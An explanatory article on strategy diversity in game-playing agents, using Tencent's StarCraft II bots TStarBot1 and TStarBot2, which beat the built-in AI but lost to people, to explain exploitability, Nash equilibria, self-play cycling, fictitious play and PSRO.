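# Strategy Diversity in Game-Playing Agents and Why Bots That Beat Scripted Opponents Can Lose to People

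## The games, the opponents and the terms

Strategy diversity is the range of distinct plans that a game-playing agent, or a group of agents, uses and can counter. An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Researchers care about this range because an agent can win nearly every game against the opponents its makers picked and still lose to a person who notices what it always does. The best-known account of this problem is *TSTARBOTS* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018). TStarBot1, a bot from the Chinese company Tencent, beat the built-in computer opponent in the video game StarCraft II at every difficulty level. It then lost consistently to people once they had worked out that it preferred one early attack, the Zergling rush.

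### A one-against-one game

StarCraft II came out in 2010 as the sequel to a 1998 game with much the same rules. It is a real-time strategy game, so nobody takes turns and a player who stops to think loses time. In a one-against-one match, each side starts with a single base and the same number of workers, usually at opposite ends of the map. Workers collect two resources, minerals and a gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. Whoever destroys all of the other side's buildings wins. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which the AI laboratory DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, opened the game to AI research.

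Workers gather the minerals needed to build more workers, so a small early lead grows. Because the minerals at any one base run out, a player who wants to keep growing builds a second base, called an expansion. Dor (2024), in *StarCraft*, a history of how people played the first game, considers the opening seconds of a competitive match more important than the closing ones. One of Dor's examples is the American professional Gregory "IdrA" Fields, who conceded a game immediately after he misclicked and cancelled a second base that was still under construction.

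Stronger units need technology. Buildings unlock other buildings in a fixed order called the technology tree. To get flying Mutalisks, for example, a player must build a Spawning Pool, upgrade a main building and then add a Spire. According to PC Gamer's *Starcraft II Glossary*, a player can at any point go all in on an attack, climb the tree or expand. Money spent on one of these can't be spent on the other two, and much of the game's strategy comes from this trade-off.

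Fog covers every part of the map where a player has no units or buildings nearby, so the only way to find out what the opponent is doing is to send a scout. Both players know the technology tree, so they can infer an opponent's plans from what the scout sees. A Spire, for example, means that Mutalisks may be coming. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) points out that the fog also lets players bluff, either by faking a commitment to one plan or by stopping the enemy scout from seeing anything.

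Each player commands one of three races, the Terran (humans), the Protoss (technologically advanced aliens) or the Zerg (a swarm of creatures), and each race has its own units and buildings. Terran and Protoss players can generally produce workers and fighters side by side, but Zerg players make both from larvae, which appear at the main building at a limited rate. Each larva can become either a worker or a fighter. According to Liquipedia's *Zerg Strategy*, a guide to the first game, the main use of this choice is to make workers for as long as possible and then, at the last moment, just enough fighters to hold off an attack. In a rush, the player instead makes fighters early and has fewer workers as a result.

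### The Zergling rush

A rush is an attack with many cheap units, early enough to catch the opponent unprepared. *In the Vernacular*, Lylirra's glossary for new players on Blizzard's website, adds that rushing can damage the attacker's long-term economy, which is why players usually regard it as an all-in move. Zerglings suit rushes because they are small, fast melee fighters, and two hatch from one larva for 50 minerals, the price of one worker.

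Players post their openings, with times, on the website Spawning Tool. In one rush there, the attacker begins with twelve workers and, 17 seconds into the game, turns one of them into a Spawning Pool, the building that Zerglings require. The attacker orders six Zerglings at 1:04 and four more at 1:40. In an economic opening from the same site, the player starts a second base at 0:52, starts the Spawning Pool only at 1:12, and orders the first two Zerglings at 2:02, almost a minute after the attacker ordered six. By the time those six have hatched and crossed the map, the expanding player may have no soldiers at all. Workers can fight, but badly, and they can't mine while fighting. According to *Pankration*, a players' guide to Zerg-against-Zerg games, these rushes usually kill workers or force the opponent to cancel the second base, and the earliest ones can end the game outright.

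The same two lists show that rushing weakens the player's economy. The rusher has 14 workers when ordering the first Zerglings. The expanding player has 18 by then, counting those still hatching, and a second base on the way. Each further larva the rusher turns into Zerglings widens the gap.

The gap matters a lot if the defender is ready, but not if the attack does enough damage. *PiG Daily Articles*, a strategy series based on the videos of Jared "PiG" Krensel, describes how a Protoss player can hold by scouting the rush, delaying the second base, taking four to seven workers off the minerals to shield the first soldier, and putting off a full battle until more soldiers arrive. The rusher will have built few workers beyond the first twelve, so any extra workers on the defender's side are already a lead. In softer versions, the attacker founds a second base soon after sending the Zerglings,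 but the player who posted one of these on Spawning Tool concedes that the attacker still ends up behind economically if the raid fails.

Whether rushing is a good idea therefore depends mostly on what the other player is doing. *Pankration*, which dates from an older version of the game with fewer starting workers, rates an early Spawning Pool as good against someone who founds a second base first, but as more or less a lost game against someone who builds the Pool at the normal time. The normal Pool starts slightly behind the early second base. The most extreme rush, with a Pool after only six workers, is bad against nearly everything, but it is useful against a player whose scouting habits the attacker already knows. The guide's example is the Korean professional Jaedong, who won with it on a map where players customarily sent their first scout along a route that would miss the attack.

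(The Spawning Tool timings belong to the twelve-worker game, which is also what the bots of 2018 and 2019 played. Blizzard cut the number to eight in June 2026, in the update that Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes* describe. By 1 October, as Kicevski (2026), in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*, reported, the company was testing a patch that would undo most of that update's balance changes.)

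### Scripts, people and copies

A scripted opponent is a program that plays by handwritten rules. The one in StarCraft II has ten levels, and the top three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing through the fog of war. Vinyals and colleagues thought it a reasonable first challenge for a learning agent, but they also called its strategies "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable". A script can hold several plans and pick one at random, so its games can differ. But the plans and their odds stay the same from game to game, so a trick that beats the script will keep working.

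Human players have always taken advantage of this. Dor calls it decoding. The player learns by trial and error what the computer tends to do and which legal moves it never makes. In one mission of the first StarCraft, an enemy with four bases and a full-sized army could overrun the player at once, but it holds back as long as the player builds nothing near a certain crash site and launches no attacks from there. Such knowledge is useless against a person, who may do something else next time, so the player has to reason from the rules and from what the scouts have seen. Dustin Browder, the lead designer of StarCraft II, admitted in a 2009 interview that Blizzard's solo campaigns had never really prepared anybody for playing online. The gap between beating scripts and beating people therefore predates learning agents and also affects human beginners.

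Unlike a script, a person remembers earlier games. Someone who loses to a strange attack can watch the recording, ask other players about it, and return with a counter. If a bot has a fixed way of playing, a person can then decode it, as players do with the computer in Dor's campaign missions.

Many game-playing agents learn instead of following a script. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. In a learning agent, the policy is often a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts this network by trial and error. The agent plays a game and receives a reward at the end, which for TStarBot1 was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm then changes the network so that choices that tended to lead to wins become more likely. After enough games, the policy wins more often against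 the opponents its developers supplied. The procedure does not directly reward it for doing well against anyone else.

Scripted opponents are weak and people will not play millions of games, so developers often use self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past versions of itself. This provides an unlimited supply of opponents that improve as the agent does. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, first learned from a large database of human games and then played against versions of itself. But if no version ever tries a certain plan, training does not reward any version for learning to counter it. How often this happens seems to vary a good deal between games.

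Developers usually freeze an agent after training. A frozen agent no longer learns, so its policy is the same in every game. Its play may still vary, because the policy can draw actions at random. But a person who loses to it can study it and return to face the same policy.

### Win rates and ratings

The simplest measure of an agent is its win rate, the share of its games that it wins. Let $w(o)$ be the chance that the agent beats opponent $o$, and $q(o)$ the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Its expected win rate is then

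$$W=\sum_o q(o)\,w(o).$$

$W$ is a weighted average, and whoever arranges the games sets the weights $q(o)$. Changing the weights can therefore change $W$ even when the agent stays the same. An opponent the agent never plays has $q(o)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, however badly the agent would do against that opponent.

Win rates are also hard to compare when one agent has faced beginners and another has faced professionals. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, corrects for the strength of the opposition. Every player has a rating $R$, and the system predicts player A's score against player B from the difference between their ratings:

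$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76 percent. After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S-E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the change. Beating a stronger player therefore raises A's rating more than beating a weaker one. Online games use related schemes for their ladders, which are public rankings where software matches strangers, mostly of similar strength. Dor notes that on the ladder of the first StarCraft, the points at stake also depended on the difference between the two players' scores. StarCraft II sorts its ladder players into leagues that run from Bronze up to Grandmaster.

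A rating of this kind reflects how strong the opponents are in general, but not what they know about this particular agent. Imagine a hundred opponents, each with a rating fixed at 1500. One bot beats each of them 95 percent of the time. A second bot always beats ninety-five of them and always loses to the other five, who have discovered how to stop its main attack. With $K$ at 20, both bots' ratings settle at about 2010, because a bot a little over 510 points above its opponents gains one point for a win and loses nineteen for a defeat. If fifty of the hundred opponents learn the trick, the second bot's win rate drops to 50 percent and its rating drifts back to 1500, even though its policy hasn't changed, while the first bot's rating stays at about 2010.

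A few losses barely change a bot's average win rate. If a bot has won 950 games out of 1,000 and then loses ten in a row to one attentive person, its win rate falls from 95 percent to 94. But that person has won every game against it, and there is no obvious reason another ten games would go differently.

Game theorists use exploitability to measure how much an agent loses to the best possible response to its play, rather than how it does on average. People are rarely thorough enough to find that response, and they have a limited number of games in which to look for it, so an opponent who studies an agent falls somewhere between the average and the worst case. The practical question is what we can infer from an agent's high win rate or rating about its results against such an opponent.

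## A StarCraft II bot that beat every scripted level and lost to people

When Tencent's researchers began work on TStarBot1, learning agents could manage small StarCraft II exercises, such as steering a few soldiers in one fight, but did poorly in full games. Sun and colleagues chose a narrow version of the full game, with Zerg against Zerg, always on the map Abyssal Reef, and with the fog of war on. For it they built TStarBot1, which used reinforcement learning, and TStarBot2, which followed hand-written rules.

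### Learning over 165 prepared actions

A human player of StarCraft II chooses among hundreds of hotkeys and thousands of mouse positions. Sun and colleagues argued that many of these choices hardly matter. A player who wants a Roach Warren, the building that unlocks a ground unit called the Roach, has to decide when to build it, which worker to use and where to put it. The timing can shape the whole game, but any worker will do, and so will most places near the base.

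The team therefore wrote 165 macro actions, each of which carries out a whole task. When TStarBot1 chooses to build a Spawning Pool, handwritten code picks a random worker and a random legal spot. Thirteen of the actions construct buildings, 22 produce units, 27 research upgrades and three manage harvesting. The other hundred are attacks. The team divided the map into nine zones, added a tenth for the entire map, and wrote one attack for every combination of starting zone and target zone. Combat units in the starting zone attack any enemies in the target zone, or gather there and wait if they find none.

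The code also contained the technology tree and hid any action the bot could not yet carry out. TStarBot1 mostly had to learn strategy: what to build, in what order, and when to attack. It chose an action about every two seconds, or 300 to 1,200 times in a game.

The bot trained only against the built-in AI, with the level for each game drawn with equal probability from levels 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10. The team tried two standard learning algorithms. Dueling double deep Q-learning (DDQN) trains a network to estimate how well the game will go after each available action, and the bot takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and limits how much they can change in one update. Training took one to two days on 3,840 processors. With PPO, the bot was winning at least three-quarters of its games against level 2 after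 about 60,000 games, against level 6 after 1.6 million, and against level 10 after about 7 million.

TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules and did not learn. One part of the program chose among five ways of attacking, from an immediate rush to raids on enemy workers with Mutalisks, and another followed one of two building plans. The team considered rushes when writing the program. One rule sent a worker to scout the site of the opponent's first expansion for signs of attack, such as massing Zerglings. The team also tried several layouts for the bot's first six Spine Crawlers, which are defensive buildings, because the layout affected whether the bot survived an early rush.

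### The scores against the built-in AI

Sun and colleagues ran 200 games at each level for TStarBot1 and 100 for TStarBot2, and counted a tie as half a win.

| Level of the built-in AI | Among TStarBot1's training opponents | TStarBot1 with PPO | TStarBot1 with DDQN | TStarBot2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | no | 100% | 100% | 100% |
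| 4 | yes | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 5 | no | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| 6 | yes | 99% | 98.3% | 99% |
| 7 | no | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 8 | no | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | yes | 97% | 95.8% | 98% |
| 10 | yes | 81% | 71.8% | 90% |

A policy that picked macro actions at random won 13 percent of its games against level 1 and none against the other nine levels, so the prepared actions alone do not explain TStarBot1's wins. Most of what TStarBot1 learned carried over to the four levels it had not trained against. The only visible dip is at level 7, where the PPO version won less often than it did against levels 8 and 9, which cheat.

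Still, a new level of the built-in AI is a fairly familiar opponent. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), a study of a StarCraft II agent based on language models, lists the program's preset strategies as timing, rush, power, macro and air. The top levels get extra income and vision, which make these strategies harder to stop but don't add any that only a person would think of.

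It is uncertain how good a human player must be to match level 10, but Sun and colleagues cite forum discussions that place it in the Platinum or Diamond league, the middle-to-upper part of the ladder. If that is right, a bot that wins 81 percent of its games against level 10 should beat most people in those leagues.

### Twenty games against people

That didn't happen when Sun and colleagues had the two bots play people from those same leagues, under the same conditions as before, in what they call an informal internal test. The number after each league is a tier within it, with 1 the highest.

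| Opponent's rank | TStarBot1, won–lost | TStarBot2, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Diamond 1 | 1–2 | 1–0 |
| Diamond 2 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Diamond 3 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 2–9 | 2–7 |

Directly under the headline *StarCraft II's best bots crushed by Tencent's AI algorithms*, Chiu wrote that human players could still beat the AI.

Sun and colleagues blamed a lack of strategy diversity. They wrote that TStarBot1 "will be unable to win once the human player starts to know" its preference for the Zergling rush. This makes sense because a rush leaves the attacker behind if the defender is ready for it.

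In another informal test, the two bots played each other. TStarBot1 won every time, again by rushing, and Sun and colleagues concluded that TStarBot2 had no strategy against it, despite its scouting rule and carefully placed Spine Crawlers. But TStarBot2 had done at least as well as TStarBot1 against the built-in AI at all ten levels, so anyone judging by those scores alone would have picked the wrong winner.

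The two bots had different weaknesses. TStarBot1 was predictable because it chose the same plan too often. TStarBot2 could not survive the rush that TStarBot1 had refined over millions of games, and adding a sixth way of attacking would not have helped. It had presumably survived some rushes by the built-in AI, whose strategies include them.

### Why TStarBot1 kept rushing

Sun and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that the training opponents were too similar. The built-in AI has several strategies, but together they cover only a small part of what people do. In game theory terms, TStarBot1 was learning a best response, the policy that scores highest against a given mixture of opponents. Its mixture consisted of six levels of one program. Once rushing wins nearly all of those games, learning a second plan earns hardly any more reward.

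The second is that the bot's exploration was too shallow. A learning agent finds new plans by sometimes trying actions other than the one it currently rates highest. In the simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, it takes a random action in a small share of its choices. This works for a Zergling rush, which needs one building, a few orders for Zerglings and an attack, but it works badly for units high in the technology tree.

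Suppose that a bot makes one choice in ten at random and has fifty actions available, so that exploration hits on any particular action about once in 500 choices. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Getting five Mutalisks takes eight particular choices in the right order, three to unlock the unit and five to produce it. In a game of 600 choices, random exploration alone would complete that sequence in fewer than one game in 25,000. Even then, the Mutalisks would probably arrive late, and the bot would never have used them before. If it lost, training would make the same choices less likely next time.

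These explanations are compatible, but Sun and colleagues tested neither. To do so, they would have had to train a second bot in the same way, except with more varied opponents or better exploration, and have it play people too.

Some of the bot's sameness also seems to have come from its design. To speed up learning, the team cut the hundred attack actions down to three. One sent fighters from anywhere to attack anywhere on the map, and the other two moved them from zone I to zone D and from zone D to zone A. Sun and colleagues write that the full set of actions can express a wide range of tactics, and that TStarBot1 tended to attack by sideways routes, but the bot they tested had few other routes available.

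TStarBot1 also had little information for noticing a prepared opponent. In these experiments, its network received overall quantities, such as resources and numbers of units, but no map of where things were. Its only record of the past was a list of its own recent actions, and none of its 165 macro actions was specifically for scouting. It might therefore have had trouble telling whether a person had built extra defences. If so, training against more varied opponents would have taught it other plans, but not necessarily when to switch to them.

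Sun and colleagues plot two patterns of play from the trained TStarBot1. In one, it attacks as soon as it has a handful of fighters. In the other, which they label EconomyFirst, it builds up and delays its first attack until it has a strong army. They add that it tended to found three or four bases, which a player relying entirely on an early attack would be unlikely to do. They don't report how often it followed each pattern, but they call the rush a "preference", and people can exploit even a preference. If a bot rushes in most of its games, a person can prepare for the rush every time and accept a small loss of efficiency in the remaining games.

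### How much the human test can support

If we treat the eleven games as independent, with the same chance of winning each time, two wins give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent for TStarBot1's true win rate against these people. The interval is wide because there were so few games, but all of it lies below the bot's 81 percent win rate against level 10. A bot with an 81 percent chance of winning each game would win two or fewer out of eleven about once in 80,000 tries. The drop from level 10 to these opponents is therefore almost certainly real, though its cause is still an open question.

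The people may simply have been better players than the level 10 AI. The claim that they were about equal rests on forum estimates. TStarBot2's record also supports this explanation. It won two games out of nine, about the same share as TStarBot1, and Sun and colleagues don't mention anyone discovering a habit in its play. If people beat TStarBot1 because they had learned to expect the rush, something else must explain why they beat TStarBot2 about as often. TStarBot2's blind spot may be the reason, since people can rush too. Or both bots may have been too weak for Diamond players, however varied the bots' play was.

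The order of the games would help decide this. If people won because they had worked out what TStarBot1 does, its wins should come early in each series and its losses late. Sun and colleagues give only totals. The two series in which TStarBot1 won once and lost twice could fit that pattern. But it lost all five games against the Diamond 2 and Diamond 3 opponents, more than half of its total losses, and there is no sign in those results that anyone needed a game or two to learn how to beat it. These players may have stopped the rush the first time they saw it. They may also have heard about it beforehand, since the acknowledgements thank only three people for testing the bots, and two of them were the team's colleagues. With so few testers, the games were also not really independent, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

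The remaining evidence is the team's own description of what happened. It deserves some weight because they had access to the recordings, or at least the players, and were describing a failure of their own bot. Their explanation is also plausible, since a rush can fail against a prepared defender. But it is based on a handful of informal games, which aren't enough to determine how much of the bot's poor record came from predictability.

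Sun and colleagues proposed self-play and randomization as remedies but left both for later. But their code release, *SC2Learner*, includes a training mode in which the bot plays past versions of itself, with the stated aim of allowing more diverse strategies. The documentation gives win rates only against levels 9 and 10 of the built-in AI, the same 97 and 81 percent as before. It also explains how a person can play against a trained agent, so anyone with enough processors to train one could repeat the human test with more games and a proper record. Several members of the team later built a stronger Zerg agent, TStarBot-X, which Han, Xiong and Sun (2020) trained with imitation and reinforcement learning.

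### Warcraft III in 2026

Beating the built-in AI has come to take far less computing power since then. On 18 October 2026 the Reddit user ToraxXx presented an agent for Warcraft III, an older real-time strategy game from Blizzard. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, reports that it wins 90 percent of its games against the game's "insane" AI, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. ToraxXx trained the agent on a single desktop computer, without any handwritten strategy. It receives numbers such as the positions and health of units, so it doesn't have to interpret the screen image.

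The agent trained against the built-in AI as well as against itself, although Voss describes the method as self-play. During training, the system kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half of its games. This gave the agent a useful signal, because wins and losses were both common. But more income only lets the script carry out its plans faster and with more units. It doesn't give the script new plans. The 90 percent is therefore a score against an opponent that the agent had already faced in training, though at other income levels, much like TStarBot1's 81 percent against level 10.

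Voss mentions no games against people. The agent may have learned through self-play to handle plans that the script never uses, and it may do well against a person who studies it. Its score against the "insane" AI is weak evidence either way.

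## Why beating a fixed set of opponents leaves a strategy open to a counter

Game theory explains how a plan can be the best choice against one set of opponents and a terrible one against another. In a small invented game, two players each secretly pick one of three openings, loosely modelled on StarCraft II. Rush attacks early, Greedy founds a second base before making any soldiers, and Safe makes defenders first. The table gives the chance that the player using the opening on the left wins.

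| | against Rush | against Greedy | against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Greedy | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Safe | 80% | 30% | 50% |

Rush beats Greedy, Greedy beats Safe, and Safe beats Rush, as in rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call this non-transitivity, and it means that the best plan depends on the opponent.

### The best response to a training pool

Let $A_{ij}$ be the chance that plan $i$ beats plan $j$. If our player picks plan $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the opponent picks plan $j$ with probability $q_j$, our player's expected win rate is

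$$p^\top A q=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,A_{ij}\,q_j.$$

A best response to $q$ is a choice of $p$ that makes this number as large as possible.

Suppose a bot trains against a pool in which 90 percent of the opponents play Greedy and 10 percent play Safe. Always rushing is the best response, because it wins $0.9\times80+0.1\times20=74$ percent of these games, while always playing Greedy wins 52 percent and always playing Safe wins 32 percent. A bot that rushed in two games out of three and played Greedy in the third would be harder to predict, but it would win only 67 percent of its games against the pool, so training for a high win rate pushes it back towards rushing. A person who has seen the bot play can then pick Safe, and the bot will win only 20 percent of those games.

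A more varied pool doesn't necessarily fix this. If we replace Greedy opponents with Safe ones, Rush remains the best response until Safe makes up 37.5 percent of the pool. Beyond that point, the best response is to play Greedy every time, which a person can beat 80 percent of the time by rushing. Against any fixed pool, some single plan does at least as well as every mixture, so the bot gains nothing by keeping a second plan. The table leaves out scouting, however. A real bot can scout before it commits to a plan, and a varied pool may teach it to change plans according to what it finds.

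### A mix that no opponent can beat

A player can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among several plans at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the bot plays Rush, Greedy and Safe with probabilities $r$, $g$ and $s$. We want every plan the opponent might pick to win exactly half of its games. Measured in percentage points above or below 50, Rush gains 30 against Greedy and loses 30 against Safe, so it breaks even when $30g=30s$. Greedy breaks even when $20s=30r$. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, the only solution is

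$$r=0.25,\qquad g=0.375,\qquad s=0.375,$$

and Safe then breaks even as well. An opponent can know these probabilities and still not win more than half of the games on average, as long as the individual draws stay secret. If both players use this mix, neither can do better by changing alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

The example is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many plans has a value $v$ for which

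$$\max_p\min_q\,p^\top A q=\min_q\max_p\,p^\top A q=v.$$

The left-hand side is the highest win rate a player can guarantee without knowing what the opponent will do. The middle expression is the lowest win rate the opponent can hold that player to. Because the two are equal, an equilibrium strategy wins at least $v$ on average against any opponent, which is the minimax guarantee. When both players have the same options, as here, $v$ is one half.

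Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case result:

$$e(p)=v-\min_q\,p^\top A q.$$

A bot that always rushes has an exploitability of $50-20=30$ points. If it rushes in 60 percent of its games and divides the rest evenly between the other plans, its exploitability is 14 points. Picking each plan a third of the time lowers this to 3.3, because Safe still wins 53.3 percent of games against it. None of these numbers depends on who was in the training pool. Exploitability figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers calculate it differently. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds up what a best response gains in each seat, while *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) takes half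 of that sum.

### How quickly a habit shows

A person doesn't need many games to spot a bot that always does the same thing. Say that before the first game, the person thinks the odds are 1 to 10 that the bot always rushes and does not mix at equilibrium. A bot that always rushes is certain to rush in the next game, whereas the mixing bot does so a quarter of the time. Each rush therefore multiplies the odds by four, and after three in a row they are

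$$\frac{1}{10}\times\left(\frac{1}{0.25}\right)^3=6.4\text{ to }1.$$

That is a probability of about 86 percent. If the person now plays Safe, the chance of winning the fourth game is about 76 percent, allowing for the possibility that the bot is mixing. The person loses nothing by trying this, since Safe wins half of its games against the equilibrium mix anyway.

Milder habits take longer to detect, and exploiting them wins fewer games. If the bot rushes in 60 percent of its games and splits the rest evenly, the odds take about fifteen games on average to climb as far, and a person who then plays Safe wins 64 percent of the time. Fifteen games is still few compared with the thousands that a frozen agent might play on a public ladder.

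### What safety costs

The equilibrium mix wins only half of its games against the pool of Greedy and Safe players, while always rushing wins 74 percent. It wins exactly half against anyone who sticks to the three plans, however badly they choose among them, so it gains nothing when an opponent is greedy too often. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for several board and card games, describes equilibrium play as perfect defence and adds that it can win if the opponent makes mistakes. But in this example the mistake has to be a fourth plan that is worse than the other three, such as attacking with workers alone.

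In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues measured this vulnerability using 43 programs, most of them from two tournaments held around 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 throws, and a player gained one point for each throw it won and lost one for each throw it lost. Choosing at random, the equilibrium strategy, averaged zero. A program called Greenberg, which predicts the opponent's next throw from the history of the match, averaged 288 points, and no other program beat it by more than about four. Always playing rock lost 610 points on average and all 1,000 against its most effective opponent. Greenberg could therefore exploit weak opponents without losing much to the strong ones in this group. Researchers have also developed safe exploitation methods that limit the risk.

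The guarantee also concerns averages. A bot at equilibrium in the example still loses half of its games, and it wins no games in about one in a thousand ten-game series against a given opponent. The guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests. In a three-player game, two opponents can jointly hurt the third, and *Student of Games* describes the guarantee as less meaningful there. One-against-one StarCraft is a two-player zero-sum game, but team games such as Dota 2 fit the theory only if we treat each team as a single player.

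### Why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest form of self-play, each new version of an agent trains against the latest one. If the first version always plays Rush, the best response is Safe, which beats it 80 percent of the time. Greedy then beats Safe 70 percent of the time, and Rush beats Greedy 80 percent of the time. After three rounds of training, each ending in a clear win over the previous version, the agent is back where it started. A developer who only compares each version with the one before would see steady progress, yet every version has an exploitability of 20 or 30 points.

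DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article on the company's StarCraft II agent, describes this as an agent "chasing its tail" and attributes it to the agent forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to an assumption that self-play relies on, that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where skill decides everything, but not in the example.

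A neural network changes its probabilities gradually instead of jumping from one plan to the next like this, but that alone doesn't stop the cycling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that when two learners in a zero-sum game follow any of a broad class of gradual learning rules, they almost always keep returning to points arbitrarily close to where they started. The average of their play over time does approach an equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this classical result with the cycling of the strategies themselves. A developer who freezes the latest version of an agent therefore gets one point on the cycle, which may be far more exploitable than the average.

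### Averaging past policies

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each new policy is a best response to a uniform mixture of all the earlier ones. To play the mixture, the agent picks one of the stored policies at random at the start of each game and follows it to the end.

Suppose again that the first policy always rushes. The second is Safe, just as in self-play. But the third faces an opponent who plays Rush half of the time and Safe the other half, and the best response is Safe again, which wins 65 percent of the time. Greedy becomes an equally good response only when Safe makes up three-quarters of the stored policies. Old plans stay in the mixture, so a new policy can't do well if it has forgotten how to beat them. After a hundred policies, if we break ties in favour of the plan already in use, the average is 24 percent Rush, 41 percent Greedy and 35 percent Safe.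 Its exploitability is 1.8 points, even though each of the hundred policies is a single plan that can be beaten at least 70 percent of the time.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average always converges to equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but convergence can take a very long time. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, so that four times as many steps would halve it. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten plans per player in which halving the distance takes about eight times as many steps. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no general limit to how slow convergence can be. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they constructed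 a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ plans per player in which the distance shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. In the game with 76 plans per player, halving the distance takes about 256 times as many steps. These games were designed to be difficult, and convergence is probably faster in most real games.

In a large game, each step means training a new neural network, and storing thousands of them is awkward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) therefore uses two networks in its method, neural fictitious self-play. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, while the other imitates the agent's own past best responses and so approximates their average. DeepMind found fictitious self-play insufficient for StarCraft. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes one change DeepMind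 made, prioritized fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays more often against the opponents that beat it.

### Growing a population of policies

A uniform average gives as much weight to an early, clumsy policy as to a strong recent one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the algorithm that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, lets the developer choose the weights. It starts with a small population of policies, often a single one that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

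1. Play every policy in the population against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game of its own, whose "plans" are whole policies, and compute a mixture over them.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes the cycling self-play described above. If it weights all policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play. If the mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the table, PSRO is a version of an older algorithm, double oracle. In the example, double oracle starts with Rush and adds Safe. The equilibrium between these two is to play Safe every time, so the next policy is Greedy. The population now contains all three plans. Its equilibrium is the 25–37.5–37.5 mix, which no policy can beat, so double oracle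 has done better with three policies than fictitious play did with a hundred.

That works because the example has only three plans. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in games where the equilibrium uses every plan, double oracle has to find them all. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved that in some games with hidden information, the number of rounds double oracle needs grows exponentially with the size of the game.

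Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether agents become too used to their training partners. In a game of laser tag, they trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. The players' combined reward fell by 34 percent on the smallest map and 72 percent on the largest. With agents trained by a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by only 5.5 and 15 percent on the same maps. The test adds both players' points together, so it measures how well a policy copes with an unfamiliar partner, not which player would win. In another game, where the agents gathered apples and could mostly ignore each other, swapping partners made almost no difference. This suggests that overfitting to training partners matters most where the right action depends on what the other player does.

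Adding policies to a population helps only if they add something new. Balduzzi and colleagues call an agent redundant if it behaves exactly like a mixture of the others. Two copies of Safe are no more useful than one, and the different levels of StarCraft II's built-in AI, which share the same few strategies, may come close to this. Surprising ways of losing shouldn't count as diversity either. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore defined the effective diversity of a population as

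$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\max(M_{ij},0),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is positive when agent $i$ beats agent $j$ and negative when it loses, and $p$ is the equilibrium mixture over the population. Agents outside the equilibrium have $p_i=0$ and contribute nothing. If one agent beats all the others, $d$ is zero.

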